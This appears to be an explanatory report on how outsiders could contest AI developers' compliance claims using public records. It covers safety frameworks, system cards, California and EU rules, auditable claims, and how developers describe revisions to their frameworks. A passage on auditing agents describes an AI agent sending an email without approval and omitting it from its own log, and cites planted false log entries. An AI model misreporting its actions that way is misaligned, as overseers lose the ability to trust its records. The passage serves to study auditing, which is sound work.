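# Challenging AI developers' compliance claims from public records

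## What a challenge procedure is, and what it would check

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish safety frameworks. These are policies on how a company tests its models for severe risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what it will do once a model reaches a stated level of danger. When a company releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. In the system card, the company often states or implies that it kept the promises in its framework.

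The company normally judges whether that statement is true. An outsider who finds a mismatch between the two documents can write to the developer, publish a post or alert a journalist. Outsiders have objected in public, for instance in the February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, but usually nobody has to answer such objections. A challenge procedure would let any outsider dispute the developer's statement before someone with the power to rule on it, using only documents and tests open to everyone.

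A challenge procedure checks compliance claims, which are developers' statements that they have done what a law, a standard or their own published policy requires. An example is "We ran every test our framework calls for before release." A statement like "Our models are safe" doesn't count, because it doesn't refer to a rule that a reader could compare with the facts.

The evidence comes from the public record, meaning the documents, logs and test results that anyone can obtain and check without the developer's permission. This includes system cards on company websites and the results of experiments that any customer could repeat on the released model. Privileged access is access to models, staff, logs or documents that the developer grants only to parties it has chosen. A challenge is a formal, reasoned objection to a compliance claim that, unlike an open letter, obliges someone to answer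 it and someone to rule on it.

### Other checks that look similar

An audit also tests a company's claims, but the auditor has privileged access and a scope that the parties agree on in advance. A challenger starts from one specific doubt and doesn't need anyone's consent, but sees much less than an auditor does.

Groups that rate AI developers on safety often read the same public documents a challenger would, but they apply their own criteria, and a developer can ignore a grade it dislikes. A newspaper exposé may rest on a leak or an unnamed source that readers can't check, and the newspaper can't order anyone to fix anything. A lawsuit ends in a binding ruling, and in some legal systems a party can force its opponent to hand over internal documents. A challenger working from public records can't demand those documents, but doesn't need to have suffered an injury that a court would recognise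 or to pay for years of litigation.

A challenge to a developer's compliance claim is easily confused with an individual's appeal against a decision that an AI system helped to make, such as the refusal of a benefit. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on "contestability" mostly concerns how such a person gets an explanation, a review and an appeal. The paper calls a rule publicly contestable only if it lets the affected person find out that AI played a part, dispute the outcome and get it corrected. But a false compliance claim may not affect any individual. If a developer skips a promised test for biological-weapons risk and nothing bad happens, its claim to have complied is still false, but nobody has a decision to appeal.

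### The parts of a procedure

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in its framework that an outside firm will test every new model's hacking ability before release. In the system card for its latest model, the developer reports that it followed the framework, but the date it gives for the outside test is a week after the release.

The **claim** is the sentence in the system card about following the framework. The **record** consists of the system card, the dated release announcement, and the version of the framework that applied on that day. The **challenger** files the objection, and a rule on standing determines who may file. The developer owes an **answer**. It might reply that the early release was a limited preview, which the framework exempts. An adjudicator then gives a **ruling** on whether the claim holds up. If the documents are inconclusive, the burden of proof determines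 which side loses. If the challenger wins, a **remedy** follows, perhaps a corrected system card or a fine. An **appeal** lets the losing side ask someone else to review the ruling.

A challenge procedure can fail at any of these points. If the developer can edit old versions of its framework without notice, the challenger may quote a promise that no longer appears anywhere. If the developer can ignore the filing, the adjudicator hears only one side. If the only remedy is a correction nobody reads, a developer loses little by making a false claim and waiting for someone to challenge it.

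*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adopts three conditions for accountability from political theory, drawing on the scholar Mark Bovens: outsiders can observe what an agent does (information), a competent body can require the agent to justify it (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). Publishing a document helps meet only the first condition.

Rost's case ratings show that information, justification and consequences don't always occur together. US regulation of AI medical devices gets the top rating because the Food and Drug Administration reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, runs advisory committees and can order recalls. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, gets a lower rating. Trade-secret claims block information about it, and neither the vendor nor the court system that uses it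 has to justify its errors in a structured forum. Yet several jurisdictions restricted or withdrew such tools after criticism, so there were sometimes consequences without a forum. These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, and another analyst could score the borderline cases differently.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, starts from why people accept authority and calls for the same parts, namely accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. He also wants remedies to fix the rule as well as the outcome. In the invented case, that would mean correcting the system card and also rewriting the framework so that "release" plainly includes or excludes a preview. Abiri's aim is public acceptance, which is broader than catching false statements, and a procedure could do well at one and badly at the other.

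### Waiting for complaints instead of inspecting

A regulator could check every developer itself instead of relying on outsiders to challenge developers' claims. The standard treatment of this choice is *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a political-science article about how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. It contrasts "police patrols", in which Congress routinely monitors agencies to find problems, with "fire alarms", in which Congress relies on outsiders to report problems and then responds.

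The main argument for alarms is that they shift the work and expense of monitoring from the legislature to private interests. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) cites McCubbins and Schwartz's observation that administrative procedures let those interests tell Congress when an agency strays from what Congress wanted. A legislature that looks passive may therefore be supervising quite well, and an agency that expects an alarm may behave better. Politicians have their own reasons to like alarms. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's point that routine monitoring takes time and brings members of Congress little electoral reward, while alarms make headlines.

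A challenge procedure would save regulators work in AI too. To look for violations itself, a regulator would need staff able to compare every developer's system card for each new release with the framework behind it. Researchers, rival companies and advocacy groups already have reasons to read these documents, and a challenge procedure would let the regulator use what they find.

Cameron and Gordon review later work that gives reasons for caution about the "sentinel", their word for whoever raises the alarm. One problem is bias. In Canice Prendergast's 2003 model of public agencies, clients complain when an agency wrongly refuses them something but not when it wrongly grants it, so their complaints reveal only the wrongful refusals. Similarly, a customer who gets a powerful AI model early has little reason to complain that the developer rushed its tests, whereas a competitor has plenty.

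Another problem is false alarms. Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec studied how judges' dissents alert a higher court to rulings it may want to reverse. If a judge's views are too extreme, she dissents even in marginal cases, and the higher court learns to ignore her.

In Cameron and Gordon's model of elections, voters can learn a great deal from a rival candidate's alarms if they can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss the alarms as fake, and voters will often disregard them. Elections differ from AI regulation, but this is a good reason to base challenges on public records. An adjudicator can open the same system card the challenger quotes and doesn't have to trust the challenger's motives.

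The obvious weakness of a challenge procedure is that outsiders can complain only about what they can see. If a developer ran a test badly and never mentioned it, an inspector with the right of entry might find out, but a challenge procedure will miss it unless an insider talks or some trace reaches the public record. How much the procedure could check therefore depends heavily on what developers must publish.

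### What the law now makes public

Until recently that was up to the developers. California changed this with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The act applies to "frontier developers", those who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

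*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased models against theft and manages risks from using its models internally. The developer largely decides the content itself. Kodama and Chen (2026) stress in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff, that whatever a large developer commits to in its framework becomes legally binding, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

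The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and this report can be part of a system card. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A summary of steps taken to fulfil a framework is very close to a compliance claim, and the law requires large developers to produce one at every covered release.

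It also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. So a developer that broke its framework can wrongly claim to have complied without breaking this rule, if it reasonably believed the claim.

A challenger still gets only summaries. The developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Other documents never reach the public. Under the full act, which AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), several of them go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public-records law. The table lists them alongside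 the published documents and the incident reports due under European rules.

| Document | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Review at least yearly; material changes go online within 30 days, with a justification | The public |
| California: transparency report | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| California: summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
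| California: critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California: anonymised overview of incidents | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Legislature and Governor |
| EU Code of Practice: serious incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office |

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how a developer can meet its duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the Code's safety chapter. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the signatories' duties began in August 2025, and they expected the European Commission to start enforcing them in August 2026.

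In some respects the Code demands more than California does. Signatories should give outside evaluators adequate access to a new model, for which the Code recommends at least twenty business days, and must analyze the root causes of any serious incident. But these evaluators have privileged access, and the incident analysis goes to the AI Office, the EU body that receives these filings. Developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission assesses them too. Outsiders therefore see very little of this information, though a regulator could learn a lot from it.

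New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of October 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to the California law, with two differences. It requires developers to put more detail in their frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. The extra detail will probably help a challenger more than the faster reporting, because it is hard to show that a developer has broken a vague promise.

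### Publication without a procedure: Canada's AI register

Canada offers a test of whether better publication would be mostly enough to make compliance claims checkable, although the evidence concerns a government's own AI systems and not a company's models. In November 2025 the federal government published a register of the AI systems its departments use or are developing. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries, from 42 organisations, and looked at what each disclosed about the data, the technology, the officials who use the system and the limits of its reliability.

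Readers can learn from the register what a system does, who built it, whether it is in use and whether it draws on personal information. One entry covers Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, a border agency search tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 separate banks of personal data. But the entry has almost nothing on how border officers review those flags, or on whether a flag is a hint or triggers a mandatory check. Nearly a quarter of all entries don't specify data practices. Many entries describe tasks in which errors are certain, such as classifying or summarising documents, but don't mention error.

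Some things are missing altogether. Chinook, a publicly criticized tool that the immigration department uses to process visa applications, does not appear under that name. Canadian departments must also complete and publish impact assessments for automated decision systems, but Das and colleagues cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a public one.

The study concludes that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability". Its findings are limited because it analysed the wording of the entries, not the systems at work, and its coding involved interpretation. It criticises the register partly for missing facts, but also for telling people affected by these systems little about how to challenge a harm. Longer entries wouldn't oblige an official to respond to someone who thinks an entry is wrong.

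Gaikwad and colleagues found something similar in North Carolina, where they read the state's AI rules and interviewed nine members of its AI Leadership Council. The state's framework for responsible AI use directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it also provides that it creates no enforceable right, so people who are not notified cannot invoke it against the agency. The researchers call this pattern "visibility-first governance" and raise the untested possibility that inventories and published plans build trust in a government's AI before anyone has a binding way to dispute it.

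California's law for AI developers is tougher than either of these because it attaches fines to broken commitments and false statements. It is closer to them on whether an outsider gets an answer. Every transparency report must include a way for a member of the public to contact the developer, but the section that requires this does not require the developer to reply.

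## Which compliance claims an outsider can show to be false

A duty to reply would help only with claims that public evidence can settle. If a developer writes that its safety committee reviewed a model before release, an outsider may have good reasons to doubt it but no evidence to show an adjudicator. Election security researchers have worked on the very similar problem of how anyone can show that a computer got an election result wrong.

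### Contestable and defensible voting systems

*Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) studies machines that let a voter choose candidates on a touchscreen and then print a paper ballot. If a voter touches candidate A and the machine prints candidate B, she may notice the error, but she can't prove it, because nobody else saw where she touched the screen. Election officials can't tell whether the machine is faulty or the voter is mistaken or lying.

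Appel and colleagues call a voting system contestable if a software error that changes the outcome "can always produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy". A system in which only the voter can see the error is not contestable, because her word is not public evidence. A system is defensible if, whenever the reported outcome is correct, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is, even if some of the software malfunctioned. Without such evidence, they can't refute a false claim that hackers changed the result.

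If voters mark paper ballots by hand, and officials store them securely and can recount them, a recount in front of witnesses will expose a scanner's miscount or confirm a correct result. Officials often don't need to recount every ballot. Appel and colleagues calculate that when the reported result is right and the winner leads by 10 percentage points, officials need to check only about 70 randomly chosen ballots. An audit of this kind has at most a 5% chance of leaving a wrong result uncorrected.

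Comparing a developer's documents with each other won't reveal an error that they all repeat. An election recount has the same limit because it only compares the count with the paper ballots. If touchscreen machines printed the wrong names on those ballots, a flawless recount could confirm the wrong winner.

Appel and colleagues defined contestability and defensibility for whole voting systems, but both properties can be adapted to compliance claims. A compliance claim is contestable if, whenever it is false, an outsider can produce evidence of this that anyone can check. It is defensible if, whenever it is true, the developer can produce evidence of this that anyone can check. Honest developers need defensibility because some challengers will be wrong.

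### Four kinds of claim

Compliance claims fall roughly into four kinds. Publication claims are about whether a document exists, and consistency claims are about whether two published documents agree. Behaviour claims describe what a released model does, which anyone with ordinary access can test. Internal claims are about events inside the company.

| Kind | Example | Contestable? | Defensible? |
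|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | "Our safety framework is on our website." | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | "Our system card covers every test our framework requires." | Yes, if the wording is definite | Yes, if the wording is definite |
| Behaviour | "The released model refuses 94% of the harmful requests in a public test set." | Yes, if outsiders can repeat the test | Yes for a fixed test, no for "never" or "always" |
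| Internal | "Our safety committee approved the release." | No, though a stray trace sometimes refutes one | No, from the developer's own records |

**Publication claims** are the easiest to settle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that committed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publishing a framework and had not done so. It also notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. These companies broke their promises, but they would be making a false compliance claim only if they said they had kept them. Anyone could then refute the claim by asking for a link to the missing document.

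An outsider can check a **consistency claim** by carefully comparing two documents, such as a developer's framework and its system card. The hypothetical developer whose outside hacking test came a week after release made such a claim when it reported that it had followed its framework. A challenger can quote the framework's rule and the dates of the test and the release, and a developer that had tested on time could rebut a challenge the same way. But if the framework calls for outside tests "as appropriate", almost no system card could conflict with it. Even a perfect match between the two documents doesn't show that the test took place.

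**Behaviour claims** let an outsider check the model itself rather than just the developer's own words. The 94% example is adapted slightly from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. To repeat such a test, an outsider needs the requests, the method for judging the answers, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model, and Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers typically withhold some of this. A request counts as public evidence if other people can send it to the same model and get similar results, whereas a screenshot of one alarming answer isn't much better than the voter's story about the touchscreen.

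One bad answer disproves a developer's claim that a model never does something, but the developer can't prove the claim with any number of good answers. *They may look and look, yet not see* (Stark and Xie, 2019) shows that feeding test votes into ballot-marking machines can't reliably detect faults large enough to change an election, partly because voters can interact with the machines in so many ways. People can use an AI model in vastly more ways. If a model gives a forbidden answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, a tester who holds 1,000 random conversations with it will see no forbidden answer about nine times in ten.

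Outsiders are also limited to testing the version that customers get. A developer may have measured dangerous abilities on a version that refuses less, so that its testers could see what the model can do. If the developer claims that this version stayed below a danger threshold, a refusal from the public product is almost no evidence about the claim, but getting dangerous help despite the safeguards is much stronger evidence against it.

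**Internal claims** are the hardest to show to be false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves why, under some simple assumptions, for AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as sending emails. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and the agent's log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. Calling the claim true would be wrong if there was a third email, and calling it false would be wrong if there wasn't, so the only safe verdict is that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

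A company's own records therefore can never, by themselves, confirm that all its actions complied with a rule or that it reported every serious incident. Zhao and colleagues extend this result to approvals that only the company recorded, which would include those of the safety committee in the table.

Protecting a log against tampering doesn't ensure that it is complete. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A tamper check detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

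Refuting an internal claim takes less evidence than confirming it. A single unapproved email is enough, provided the list of approvals is complete. A developer may also accidentally reveal that its claim is false, as the invented developer did by publishing the date of its late test. But an outsider can't count on such slips, and a claim is contestable only if evidence is available whenever it is false.

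An outsider may be able to check part of an internal claim if someone other than the developer publishes a relevant record. For example, if the outside testing firm publishes its own dated report, a challenger can compare that report, which the developer doesn't control, with the developer's release notice. That part of the internal claim then becomes a consistency claim.

### What a claim must contain

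Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy it refers to, including the version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed to settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, meaning what the records would have to show for each verdict

All of these must be in place before anyone reaches a verdict. This requirement comes from professional auditing, where an auditor checks that suitable criteria and obtainable evidence exist before taking on a job. A claim that every action met a policy can be judged "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", and an auditor who chooses "undecidable" must name the missing record.

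In the chapter's worked example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, under version 3 of a stated policy. Under that policy, each email needs a server-issued permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve that permission before the email is sent. For one email, the log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in a chat window, but the server holds no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the whole claim. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log, so the verdict is "undecidable". The case is invented, and Zhao and colleagues say they did not test the method.

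The auditor in this example can obtain logs from inside the firm, which a challenger can't. For a challenge procedure, the records a claim depends on would have to be public. Take an invented but familiar sort of promise: "We rigorously test our most capable models for dangerous cyber abilities before deployment." A challenger could argue for years about "rigorously", "most capable" and "deployment". After a release, the developer could instead make this claim:

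> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, we released no new model to the public, including previews, until an outside firm had published a dated report confirming that it had completed the hacking tests in section 4 of our safety framework, version 3.

An outsider can check the developer's claim that a testing report preceded every release by using the developer's release notices, the reports on the testing firm's website, and version 3 of the framework. The claim is true if every release has an earlier report and false if even one does not. If a date is missing or unclear, whoever bears the burden of proof loses the dispute.

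An outsider can contest this claim because a public release is hard to hide and anyone can see that a report is missing. An honest developer can defend it by pointing to the reports. But the claim is much narrower than the original promise. It leaves out models that the developer shares privately with selected customers, and it doesn't address whether the tests were any good. A developer whose outside firm finished testing on time but published late would also lose a challenge, even though the safety work was done. A regulator might reasonably accept these drawbacks in exchange for a claim it can check, but it should be aware of them.

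### How much of the present record would pass

Three studies have scored AI companies' promises or safety practices. None counts how many commitments an outsider could contest, but they give a fair idea of where the problems are.

In a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

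These percentages measure how thorough a framework is against a deliberately demanding standard, so a score of 18% doesn't mean outsiders can check 18% of the promises. Scoring also took judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers scored.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and often it isn't clear who has the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and many of their thresholds are defined with words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. Many consistency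 claims would therefore fail the condition in the table.

An older study shows how much vague wording matters, even to careful readers. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged about 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

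Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. A company might have excellent security and prefer not to describe it, which is the usual difficulty with checking claims about internal practices.

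Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. An adjudicator would face the same problem, with much more at stake. For example, Meta received credit on the commitment to protect children for working with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. If Meta claimed to have kept that commitment, the wording would support both Meta and a challenger who called the claim false.

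The most recent of the three is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index's own panel graded the companies' safety frameworks but reused SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so the low marks there are only partly independent of the earlier study.

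The index also draws on a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered and the other four companies did not. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing policies. Others concern outside testing before release, the company's own use of its models, and its safety teams. Public documents often don't cover these matters, and a company that answers has at least made a statement on the record that somebody could later use as evidence against it.

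But a survey answer is still the company's own account. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' answers and has to assume they are true. Its survey makes more internal claims public but doesn't give outsiders a way to contest them.

### Would developers simply promise less?

A developer that can lose a challenge only when someone proves its claim false has a reason to make claims that nobody can disprove. For example, it is fairly safe if it promises "appropriate measures" but can lose a challenge if it names a numerical threshold. California's law may strengthen this incentive, since it fines large developers for breaking commitments whose content they mostly choose themselves.

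Some evidence supports this worry. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, though they consider this part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. They also report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. This fits the objection, but it doesn't establish why xAI dropped the thresholds. Companies can also have better reasons for loose wording. Nobody knows exactly which test results should trigger which safeguards, and a company that sets a number too early may choose the wrong one.

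A regulator can respond by prescribing the form of a company's claims. Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that the company has met it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a fuller version for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They want authors who claim that a powerful model is safe enough, or adequately safeguarded, to submit a "claim inventory". It would list each such claim, the materials needed to evaluate it, the model version tested, the test conditions and the degree of uncertainty.

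Each claim would also go into one of three tiers. By default, authors publish enough for others to repeat the test. If publication would be dangerous, they show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and the claim counts as strong but qualified. If they can't show the material even in confidence, they may mention the claim but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. Authors who abuse the tiers could have their paper rejected.

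The last tier deals with the incentive to be vague. Authors can keep their evidence secret, but the claim is then worth less to them. But a conference can impose this only on the papers it publishes, and developers publish their own system cards. The proposal would also start small, with a checklist in the first year and a pilot of at most five confidential reviews in the second.

A law could similarly require developers to specify the scope, records and decision rule for each commitment in their safety frameworks. Omitting a decision rule would then itself be a violation, which anyone could show by comparing the framework with the law. Developers could no longer avoid challenge by being vague.

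This reply is only partly right, because a developer could comply with a rule about form by making precise promises that require very little. It might commit to one easy test, or set a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. Regulators would also have to require some minimum content, so they need to know which promises are realistic. The 54% figure is useful here because every practice that contributes to it already appears in at least one company's framework.

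The objection is therefore strong when developers write their own promises and the procedure only checks them. It is much weaker if the law also sets the form and minimum content of those promises, though much then depends on how well the regulator chooses the minimum.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics might be able to prove a mismatch between OpenAI's framework and its system card for the model, if the framework was clear enough about what it required. They could not use those two documents alone to prove which safeguards OpenAI had in place internally. A good challenge would keep to the mismatch, quote the version of the framework in force on the release date, and state in advance what answer from OpenAI would refute it.

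## What makes a public record fit to rely on

A challenger who quotes a developer's safety framework has to show that those words were in force on the release date. A record can settle this only if it is complete, dated, attributable to the developer, impossible to alter without a trace, and explicit about what changed between versions.

Suppose the invented developer whose outside hacking test came a week too late rewrites its framework a month after the release to permit late tests. If the old version is no longer available, the challenger has no rule to quote. If the versions are undated, nobody can tell which one applied on release day. If the only surviving copy is a file on the challenger's laptop, the developer can deny having written it. If the developer can replace the file without changing the link, the adjudicator may open a different text from the one the challenger read. And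 if the developer never explains what it changed, most readers won't know the rule used to be stricter.

### How developers describe their own revisions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader can learn about a framework's revision from the developer's own account of it. The study covers the twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Zhu collected every public version (43 files) and whatever each developer published to explain its revisions.

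Seven of the twelve had published more than one version, giving nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five pairs. For six others, the developer listed individual changes, and for four it described the revision in prose. The remaining four pairs were all xAI's, and xAI didn't explain the changes. Zhu traced twelve pairs in detail, leaving out mainly the redlined ones.

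Zhu tracked commitments, meaning any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". Zhu looked for each commitment in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Together with new commitments, this produced 710 entries. A change counts as material if it affects a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. New wording with the same force doesn't count.

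Zhu then asked what someone would learn about each material change from the developer's account alone. A change is announced if the reader would know that this commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

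> strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
>
> lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's revision of its framework from the beta to version 2, for example, contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 57% (24/42) under the strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, and 24% (10/42) under the lenient rate, which does not.

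| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
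| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Developers can announce even unflattering changes clearly, as Meta did when it wrote in its change log that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve, and described this only as "adjusting the update cadence". In its beta, OpenAI committed to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. In version 2, only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remains, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log mentions this.

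The overall rates exclude xAI, whose four revisions contained 88 material changes, because it published no account to compare with the text. The rates also exclude Anthropic's redlined revisions, which score zero by definition. The 64% figure therefore applies only where a developer wrote a list or a narrative, and it isn't an industry average.

Zhu also found that 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, or 75%, loosened the commitment by weakening, removing or relocating it. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in a single Meta revision. If those are included, a little under half of all material changes loosened a commitment, so the 75% doesn't show that frameworks became weaker overall.

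Developers also announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Developers were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but they were more often vague about weakenings. Zhu notes that organisations that display good rules to outsiders would be expected to talk more about what they add than what they drop, but doesn't claim that anyone hid changes on purpose.

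### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, then decided the doubtful cases. All the later checks also used Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's two revisions. Agreement between the models is therefore evidence that they can apply Zhu's rules consistently, but weak evidence that an independent human reader would apply them the same way.

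The coders agreed well on which changes were material but much less well on which ones a developer had announced. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, their agreement with Zhu on announcements was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes, so the disagreement didn't change the overall rate much.

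The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries, mostly because Zhu moved changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on the unit counted. If the unit is a whole section of a framework, and one announced change is enough for the section to count as announced, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

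Zhu has no comparable figures for other regulated documents, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusually high. It seems safe to conclude only that a reader who relies on a developer's own summary will miss many changes to its promises, and that the share missed depends a lot on how generously one treats vague hints.

### A duty to list every change

California requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU Code of Practice asks for a changelog of how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy both with general statements about the revision, and proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text.

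Some evidence suggests that lists help. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58), and length in words had a weaker correlation (−0.24), but eight revisions are too few to be confident about either. Anthropic explained its version 3.0 in about 14,000 words and still left 58 of 86 material changes silent on the strict measure. There is also no sign that California's justification duty has helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, though these numbers are also small.

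A redline comes close to what Zhu wants. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, Anthropic's version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the change log and version history together omitted two of them by the strict measure. But a redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a dropped safeguard, so a developer could comply with a redline rule and still bury an important change among trivial edits. Also, for two of the five changes, nothing Anthropic published gave the direction of the change.

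Requiring a developer to list all material changes between versions would be useful mainly because the developer would have to make a statement that outsiders can test. "These are all the material changes we made" is a consistency claim, and a challenger can refute it by quoting one material change that the list omits. A developer that publishes only a general explanation never makes that claim. The list would also save outsiders some work, though anyone who has both versions can produce a redline in seconds.

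Changelogs may become common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, added a changelog section to its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), between the August and November versions.

### Who keeps the old versions

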